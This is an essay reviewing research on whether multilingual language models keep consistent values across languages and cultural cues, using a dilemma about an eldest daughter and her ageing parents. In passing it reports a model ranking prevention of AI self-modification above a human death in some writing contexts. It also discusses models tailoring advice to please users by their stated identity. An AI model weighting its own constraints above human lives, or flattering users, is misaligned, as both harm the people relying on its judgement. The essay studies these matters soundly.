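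### Are there neurons for particular cultures?

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for "culture neurons", which were active mainly on texts from one of six cultures. In four models, an average of 56.7% of these neurons were not also specific to the culture's language. Setting a culture's neurons to zero made the models worse at predicting texts from that culture, with little effect on texts from the other cultures. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons that were not language-specific accounted for about 76% of this decline.

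Namazifard and Galke also found no neurons shared by all the cultures, and concluded that cultural representations are highly specific. But their method selects neurons that respond to some cultures much more than to others. It would tend to leave out a neuron that responds equally to all six, so this finding is weak evidence that no such neurons exist.

*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) found general culture neurons in six models, using a method that estimates how much each neuron contributes to a correct answer. These neurons make up less than 1% of the total. The next table shows the effect of switching them off in Gemma-3-12B.

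| Test | Before | Culture neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday cultural knowledge | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 |
| Etiquette | 58.5 | 52.0 | 57.6 |
| Predicting a country's survey answers on values | 64.1 | 58.5 | 64.0 |
| Common sense | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 78.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |

Results on everyday knowledge fell most in all six models. Results on the values test fell significantly in only three. That test only measures whether a model can predict what people in a country value, which it could do without giving any weight to those values itself.

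Yamamoto and colleagues also found neurons tied to particular countries. Switching off the neurons for Mexico harmed answers about Mexico the most, followed by answers about Spain, which suggests that related cultures share some neurons. The pattern was less clear for etiquette. The researchers could not reproduce Namazifard and Galke's results in Gemma-3-12B, where the neurons selected by the earlier method had almost no effect on test scores. Both teams found neurons that matter for some cultural task, but it is too early to conclude that each culture has its own place in the network.

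### Studies of values

In 2026, two teams steered models' values directly. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote dilemmas about twelve "Chinese Social Values", including patriotism, harmony, freedom and integrity, and translated them into five other languages. They gave the dilemmas to two Qwen models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Mistral's average support for the options that upheld these values was 63.6 in Chinese, 88.1 in English and 91.4 in Russian. Qwen3-8B's stayed between 89.0 and 93.7 in the four languages with detailed results.

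Xu and colleagues computed a direction for each value by taking the average state for options that upheld it and subtracting the average state for options that violated it. Steering along these directions raised support for the values by an average of 5.87 points. Directions derived from Chinese also raised support in the other five languages. Steering lowered Qwen3-8B's scores on general knowledge tests by less than half a point.

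This fits the idea that the languages share a representation of a value but differ in how strongly it influences the answer. However, the option that violated a value usually put personal or short-term gain first, so the directions may represent something as general as being conscientious instead of selfish, which is hardly specific to China. Mistral's low support in Chinese may also reflect poor Chinese, since it was trained mostly in English. Dilemmas in which both options honour a value, such as loyalty to parents against personal freedom, would better test cultural weights.

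In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) turned questions from the World Values Survey into choices, such as whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They steered small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma along two dimensions from the survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression.

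Steering also moved the models along the dimension the researchers were not trying to change, by 72% to 81% as much as along the intended one. Adding a detailed description of a person from the target country reduced this to between 53% and 74%. Steering alone also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by 2 to 4 percentage points.

So values in these models do not change independently. The two dimensions are also correlated across countries (*r* = 0.47), and the models may have learned the connection from text. The connection could also come from the scenarios, if the secular and self-expressive options both sound more modern. When 65 Vietnamese people answered the survey questions and the matching scenarios, their answers were significantly related for only six of the ten topics, so some scenarios may not measure the values they were written for.

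Values that a model expresses on its own may work differently from those it expresses on request. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found that some neurons contribute to both kinds of expression and others to only one. This is another reason to be cautious about answers a model gives in an assigned role.

None of these studies shows that a language or country cue brings out a separate set of values inside a model. Researchers could test this with Xu and colleagues' directions by measuring whether switching a dilemma from English to Chinese moves the model's internal state along a value's direction, and then canceling that movement. If the difference between the English and Chinese answers disappeared while the model's account of the facts stayed the same, the language probably changed how much weight the model gave that value. If the difference remained, something else must have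 caused it, perhaps the model's assumptions about the people in the dilemma.

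## How far the comparison between bicultural people and models holds

Nobody has yet traced how a cultural cue leads to a change of values inside a model and then to an answer. Much of what people conclude about models that switch therefore rests on comparing them with people who switch. The comparison can be reassuring, since a colleague who grew up in two cultures can be as reliable as anyone else, but it can also be worrying, since a stranger can easily change a model's input.

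### The comparison as an argument

Researchers have defended parts of both arguments below, but the numbered premises are a reconstruction, and so are the objections that name no one. The hopeful argument is:

1. Some bicultural people give different answers depending on which of their cultures a cue brings to mind.
2. They are still recognisable moral agents. Others can hold them to their word and can usually predict what they would refuse to do.
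3. Some language models also change their answers with the language or country in the prompt.
4. Whatever holds a bicultural person's values together while she switches has a counterpart in these models.
5. So a model that switches may also have values that hold together.

The worried argument is:

1. Context decides which values guide some of a model's answers.
2. The people who write a model's prompts control most of its context.
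3. No value that the model keeps in every context limits what they can bring out.
4. So whoever sets the context selects the values.

The hopeful argument starts from a claim that is weaker than it once looked. In six preregistered experiments in Hong Kong, showing people pictures of a culture did not shift them towards it on average. The argument could rest instead on the everyday observation that people behave differently with their grandparents and their colleagues, but those are ordinary changes of manner. Where psychologists have measured values, the average shifts were small. People staying trustworthy through small shifts is weak evidence about an agent whose values change a great deal.

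Models don't always switch either. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared the values that models expressed in English and Chinese. GPT's answers differed significantly between the languages on how far people should avoid uncertainty and plan for the long term, while DeepSeek's differed on long-term planning and accepting unequal power. There was no significant difference for most other values and models. The paper suggests that models may fit their answers to one common profile, which could be a blend of cultures or mostly reflect one. The test could also have missed real differences, so the result doesn't show that models express the same values in both languages.

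Even if bicultural people and models both switch frames, the hopeful argument holds only if whatever keeps people's values consistent also exists in models. One indirect way to check is to test whether the values a model expresses stay the same when they should.

### Tests of value stability

*Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, a 2023 paper by Kovač and co-workers, made an early case against the hopeful argument. It proposed that a model contains many perspectives at once, learned from texts by many people, and that every prompt brings out one of them. It rejected the habit of treating a model as an individual with its own values.

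In one study, researchers gave GPT-3.5 a questionnaire on ten personal values, such as tradition, achievement and benevolence, after showing it unrelated material. Conversations about chess, grammar or jokes changed its scores on all ten values, and Wikipedia paragraphs about different kinds of music changed nine. The model also scored lower on benevolence when the questions came as C++ code than when they came in a chat.

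Psychologists don't look for an effect like this in bicultural people. A programming language has no obvious connection with caring about others, whereas a picture of the Great Wall has some connection with Chinese ideas about groups. However, the main experiment used a single model from March 2023. Its scores varied within each context only because the researchers shuffled the answer options 50 times, so even a small change between contexts could be statistically significant.

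In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) extended the work to 21 models. They ranked each model's ten values after a conversation on one topic and again after a conversation on another, then correlated the two rankings. They compared these correlations with figures from studies that followed people for years.

| Model or group | Correlation between value rankings |
|---|---|
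| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.84 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.73 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, tuned for chat | 0.47 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, base model | 0.17 |
| People, from age 10 to 12 | 0.66 |
| People, from age 20 to 28 | 0.59 |

The comparison is biased in the models' favor, because the people had years to change while the models faced only a change of topic. Still, every tuned model was more stable than its base version, so post-training seems to make a model's expressed values more stable.

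Models were less stable when they played assigned characters. Kovač and colleagues ranked the characters on each value and checked whether the order held across conversations. The highest correlation was 0.50. When Mixtral played Tolkien characters, the correlation fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43, as the characters' values became more alike. If the same happens with cultural roles, a model told to answer as an average Chinese person may gradually return to its usual answers.

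Newer models may be more consistent from one conversation to the next. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), five of six models gave symptom scores that varied by only 2% to 4% on average between conversations. Within a conversation of nine exchanges, though, the scores rose in four of the five models tested. Symptoms aren't values, but the result suggests that researchers should test for drift within conversations as well as differences between them.

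Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible options. They varied the model's role, the topic and the randomness of its answers, and also gave eleven of the models a Russian version. The models' ranking stayed largely the same, even when their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. This shows that the differences between models persist, but not that each model's values are stable. If one model's score falls from 70 to 50 and another's from 60 to 40, their ranking is unchanged even though both scores have changed a lot.

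In the largest recent test of how a model's task matters, *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. In one experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes, such as saving a life in a certain region, receiving money or curing Alzheimer's disease. They did this while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task.

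The broad ranking of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also changed. For the median pair, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, so a model that would give up ten of something in one context might give up about 25 in another.

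That figure probably overstates the usual change. It compares the two most extreme of five estimates, so random error alone would push it above 1. The ratio also becomes unstable when the model places almost no value on one of the outcomes. The typical change between two contexts was a factor of 1.55, and random error is unlikely to explain all of it. When a Llama model compared countries, changing the task significantly affected its choices in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording the prompt and 5% for changing the randomness.

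A choice can change while the underlying preference stays the same. Someone writing a Reddit post for a client may pick the option that suits Reddit without changing her own opinion. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what users expect.

The values Claude expresses also vary by language in real conversations. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 309,815 conversations in 20 languages and controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and the most rigour in English and Russian. Some of this is only a difference in tone, but Anthropic points out that two people who ask about the same business plan in Hindi and Russian may come away with different impressions of its quality. If one of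 those impressions is false, the difference affects honesty as well as tone.

A Claude model labelled the values in these conversations, and The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that Anthropic could not fully rule out language bias in the labels. If the model labelled politeness in Hindi as warmth, it would record more warmth in Hindi conversations whatever Claude's values were.

### Two audiences and one memory

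A bicultural person has two cultures to reconcile, while a model learns from text by people from almost every culture. Two cultures form only one pair that can conflict, but twenty form 190. A model wouldn't have to settle each conflict separately if it had a general principle for all of them, but it can't reach one the way Tadmor and Tetlock describe a person doing it, by gradually working out how to live with two particular groups of people.

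That route depends on having to justify oneself to both. A woman who tells her mother that family comes first and her manager that work comes first will remember what she told each of them, and the contradiction may trouble her. A model usually handles its conversations separately. It can advise one daughter to stay with her parents and another to leave, and nothing in either conversation leads it to compare the two answers. Storing notes about each user would not change this, because the conflicting advice goes to different people.

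Anthropic's constitution for Claude discusses whether Claude should act on its own when it discovers a fraud. Anthropic points out that Claude often has limited context within a conversation and can't take time to reflect or consult trusted colleagues, and that its errors can repeat across many conversations. A bicultural person who handles a dilemma badly usually has time to notice before repeating the mistake thousands of times.

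Developers can partly make up for this by comparing a model's answers across many languages and training it to resolve conflicts between them. But the consistency of the model's values would then depend on a company's decision about which differences to remove. That would support the hopeful argument less than a model that notices and resolves its own conflicts.

Bicultural people also feel loyalty to people in both cultures, and some feel torn. Research on bicultural identity integration suggests that this conflict affects whether a person moves towards or away from the culture that a cue represents. Models have no established counterpart to this conflict. They can write about feeling torn, but that isn't strong evidence that they feel it. Marks and colleagues suggest that models express emotions because they simulate a human-like character, and people often write about emotions.

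Hu and colleagues say that the cultural patterns in a model's output come from training and from how people use the model, and do not reflect internalised beliefs, values or stable mental schemas. On this view, the comparison with bicultural people fails from the start. However, their main evidence is that the model's answers only partly match human patterns, and people's own answers often fail to match those patterns too. Inconsistent output is some evidence against a coherent cultural mind, but it doesn't show that no part of a model works like a value.

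The lack of felt loyalty could make models easier to study. When a person moves away from a culture after a cue, researchers always have to consider hurt pride, which is not an obvious explanation for the same shift in a model. But the lack of loyalty also removes a reason to be consistent. A person who betrays one side of her family may feel ashamed and try to do better, and people who trust her rely partly on that shame.

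### Whether pretraining resembles a mixed upbringing

A small body of research by Martin and Shao suggests that people whose families mixed two cultures at home are less likely to switch. Pretraining looks like an extreme case of this mixing. A model may learn from a Chinese news report, a Nigerian novel and an American advice column in the same round of training, and it uses the same weights for all of them, so we might expect it to blend cultures rather than switch between them.

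A child in a mixed home often can't tell which culture a habit came from, but a text usually contains clues to its source, such as its language, the places and people it names, and the conventions of a newspaper or forum. A model predicts the text better if it uses these clues. Marks and colleagues make this point about individuals, arguing that a language model needs some model of Barack Obama to continue one of his speeches.

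A simplified case shows how training rewards this. Suppose that English-language crime reports explain a crime by the offender's character 70% of the time and by the situation 30% of the time, that Chinese-language reports do the reverse, and that the model sees equal numbers of both. Training scores each prediction by how surprising the actual text was, which researchers can measure in bits. A model that blends the two and always gives 50% has an average surprise of 1 bit. A model that recognises the source and predicts accordingly has an average surprise of

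0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) ≈ 0.88 bits.

Training lowers the average surprise, so it favours the model that switches. If a report gave no sign of where it came from, 50% would be the best prediction, and training would favour the blend. Much English text gives no such sign, since people all over the world write it and many don't mention where they live.

Pretraining therefore probably teaches a model to mix cultural patterns when a text's origin is unclear and to keep them separate otherwise. This is compatible with the evidence that models share many concepts across languages, because a model can use one concept of duty and still predict that people in one place will mention it more often than people in another.

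Neither habit is enough to establish what the model values. A good novelist can write convincing dialogue for a priest and a gangster without living by either one's code. Pretraining teaches a model how people in each culture talk, but a later stage of training has more influence on which of these patterns appear in its advice.

### One assistant character

Post-training has no close equivalent in a bicultural person's life. It would be as if, after she had grown up, a company gave her thousands of examples of how to behave and adjusted her until she behaved that way.

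Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured how fine-tuning changes the opinions in models' answers. They trained four small base models on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, and checked the models' answers to questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. On immigration, WildChat raised a Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised that share by one point and made the same model more supportive of immigration.

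Further training on people's preferences changed the model's positions little, because the preferred and rejected answers in the usual datasets express much the same values. When the researchers built a dataset in which those answers expressed clearly different values, the model's positions could move again. So a model's positions can depend on which texts a developer chooses, even if nobody chose them for their politics. The experiments used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger assistants may respond differently. A stance on immigration is also narrower than a value.

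If the persona selection hypothesis is right, we should compare people with the Assistant, the character that post-training draws out, rather than with the network itself. Marks and colleagues think it can be risky to attribute beliefs or values to the network, but reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant. A model's answers could then change in two ways. The Assistant might adapt to a Chinese user, much as a bicultural person adapts to her grandmother. Or the network might shift towards another character, more like an actor who changes parts, and the hopeful argument doesn't cover this second case.

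Marks and colleagues cite evidence that some conversations, such as emotional ones, can move a model's internal state away from the region associated with the Assistant. A question about a dying parent is emotional, so researchers who find that a model's advice changes should check whether its internal state has left that region.

The comparison may also weaken over time. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary of the hypothesis, raises the possibility that longer and more intensive post-training will make assistants less like the human characters in their pretraining text. Findings about bicultural people would then be a poorer guide to assistants, even if the assistants' answers became more consistent.

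### Who sets the context

Evidence supports the worried argument's claim that prompts influence models. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, a single sentence about the user's country made the advice more collectivist. Jeripity Venkata points out that people could exploit this, since anyone can claim to be from any country. Trhlik and colleagues conclude more broadly that evidence of a model's safety in one context gives limited assurance about its safety in another.

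Employers, recruiters and governments also arrange people's surroundings to try to bring out the values that suit them. But a person can go home, talk to a friend and remember that the recruiter seemed too friendly. Even if people and models were equally sensitive to context, a model would be easier to manipulate, because whoever writes its prompts controls nearly everything it reads, can try a thousand versions without the model remembering any of them, and can reuse the one that works on every copy.

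The argument goes too far in supposing that nothing limits what a prompt can bring out. In the same audit, the average advice was on the individualist side of the scale for every combination of language and country except Hindi prompts that said the user was from India, which averaged 2.93, just below the midpoint of 3. The cues moved the advice within a range that training presumably set. But nobody in the audit was trying to push a model out of that range, so determined users may get further.

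A narrower range shifts power from the people who write prompts to the people who train models. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that many ethical traditions put family or community above individual autonomy, and that Anthropic admits its framework is not fully neutral between ethical positions. Lawfare expects governments that dislike the values in one company's model to want models with different ones. A user in Riyadh who objects to a model's values might reasonably not be reassured that prompts can't change them.

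### An ageing parent, in English and in Chinese

One of the audit's dilemmas makes the arguments easier to judge. An eldest daughter has a job offer abroad, but her ageing parents need support and her younger siblings can't manage alone. Her parents say they will be fine, but she can see that they are struggling.

Suppose a model asked in English advises her to take the job and arrange help for her parents, but asked in Chinese advises her to stay until their care is settled. These answers are invented, but the direction of the difference is plausible. When the prompt stated no country, advice across all ten dilemmas averaged 4.23 in English and 3.95 in Chinese, on a scale where 5 is strongly individualist. When the prompt said the user was from China, it averaged 3.50 in both languages.

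The model could have applied the same principle to different circumstances. The principle might be that she should go if someone else can look after her parents properly. The question doesn't say what care is available, so when the text is in Chinese, the model may assume that good care is harder to find. That assumption may be wrong, but it wouldn't mean that the model's values had changed.

It could also have given duty and autonomy different weights. Imagine that it counts each weekly hour of help the parents need as one point in favour of staying, and the job as 20 points in favour of going. With equal weights, it advises staying if the parents need more than 20 hours. If Chinese raises the weight on duty to 0.7 and lowers the weight on autonomy to 0.3, it advises staying above

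0.3 × 20 / 0.7 ≈ 8.6 hours.

For parents who need 15 hours of help, the model's advice would then be "go" in English and "stay" in Chinese, even though the facts are the same. Researchers could look for this by gradually raising the number of hours in each language and noting where the advice changes.

A third possibility is that the model had learned that people who write in Chinese tend to approve of staying, and tailored its advice to please the woman. Jeripity Venkata calls a related pattern, in which a model responds to the user's country whatever the language, "sycophancy to stated identity". That term implies that the model is trying to please the user, which the audit's scores can't establish, because a model that weighed duty differently for Chinese users would produce the same scores.

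Follow-up questions could separate these explanations:

| Follow-up | One principle, different circumstances | Different weights on duty and autonomy | Guessing what the asker expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the parents' health, money and available care in both languages | The answers become the same | The answers still differ | The answers still differ |
| Ask in Chinese about parents in Toronto, and in English about parents in Chengdu | The advice follows where the parents live | The advice follows the language | The advice follows who the asker seems to be |
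| Say which answer the asker hopes for | Little change | The answers still differ between languages | The advice follows the hope |
| Show the model both earlier answers and ask if they conflict | It names a fact that separates them and keeps to it in new cases | It prefers one, depending on the language | It prefers the one the asker seems to like |

The questions with mixed cues help separate the effects of language, location and identity, which usually go together. For example, a woman might write in Chinese about her parents, who live in Toronto near excellent care. If the model recommends staying because she writes in Chinese, different circumstances are a poor explanation for its advice.

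When researchers show the model both answers, they should use a new conversation, not say which language each answer came from, and repeat the comparison in both languages with the order reversed. Otherwise the model may favour the first answer, or the one that sounds more natural in the language of the conversation. Researchers should judge the model's explanation, as they would a bicultural person's, by whether it also predicts answers to new cases.

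Real answers may not fit neatly into one category. The woman's expectations are sometimes a relevant circumstance, because a daughter who believes she ought to stay may feel guilty for years if she leaves, and a good adviser would take that into account. But the adviser should ask her what she believes rather than infer it from her language. Many Chinese speakers would take the job, and a model that assumes otherwise may push one of them into a life she didn't want.

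### What coherence could require

Whether a model that gives both answers has coherent values depends partly on the standard we use for coherence. The least demanding standard is a stable core, meaning that some commitments hold in every context even if others vary. A model could meet this standard by never lying to a user in any language, even if its answers about ageing parents differed between languages.

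There is some evidence that models have a core of values that holds across contexts. Trhlik and colleagues found that the broad ranking of outcomes stayed the same when the task changed. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) identified 3,307 values in Claude's conversations. Many varied with the context, but Claude typically supported prosocial values and resisted ones such as moral nihilism. However, a core this general gives little guidance. Almost everyone would rather cure Alzheimer's disease than owe money, but that preference doesn't help someone decide whether to leave her parents.

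Even core values that look firm may not hold in some contexts. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts. This is one striking result picked from many comparisons, so it needs to be replicated. Still, it shows why researchers should decide in advance which commitments are core and then search for contexts where the model doesn't keep them.

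A second standard allows answers to vary as long as they all follow a defensible rule. "Advise her to stay only if nobody else can care for her parents" is such a rule, and people who disagree with it can still see why someone would hold it. The rule has to be defensible because a model that always told people what their neighbours would approve of would also be consistent, yet it would confirm the fear that whoever sets the context selects the values.

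Requiring the model to state its rule may be too strict, since many wise people would struggle to state theirs. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's hope that Claude will be skilful in ethical practice, in a way that people from many traditions would recognise as sensible and "culturally savvy". Researchers could test this by showing people from both countries translations of Claude's English and Chinese advice and asking whether each answer suits the family described. But there is no agreed rule yet to test Claude against. Anthropic says that the constitution does not specify how Claude's values should vary between languages, and that the company does not know how much of the variation is desirable.

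The third standard is endorsement on reflection. A person meets it if, after reviewing everything she has said in both settings, she would stand by it or change what she can't defend. This is closest to what people usually mean by knowing your own mind, and it is the hardest standard to test in a model. Anthropic has shown the full constitution to four Claude models and asked each one 25 times whether it endorsed the document. A "yes" would be weak evidence, because a model trained to follow a document is likely to approve of it, and one that tends to agree might approve of a different document too.

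A more informative test would show the model altered versions of the constitution, some with more weight on family duty and some with less, and ask in several languages whether it endorses them. If it endorsed whichever version it had just read, its approval would mean little. If it kept rejecting the same changes for the same reasons, that would look more like reflection. The case of the woman with the ageing parents could then be a final check, since a model that has rejected a greater weight on family duty in both languages should not go back to advising her differently in Chinese when the facts are the same.

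A person who realises she has been making conflicting promises to her two families can apologise and behave differently from then on. A model may never carry such a conclusion into its next conversation. It can identify a similar conflict in its answers, explain it well, and still give the old answer to the next person who asks, unless a developer trains the change into it or puts it in the prompt.
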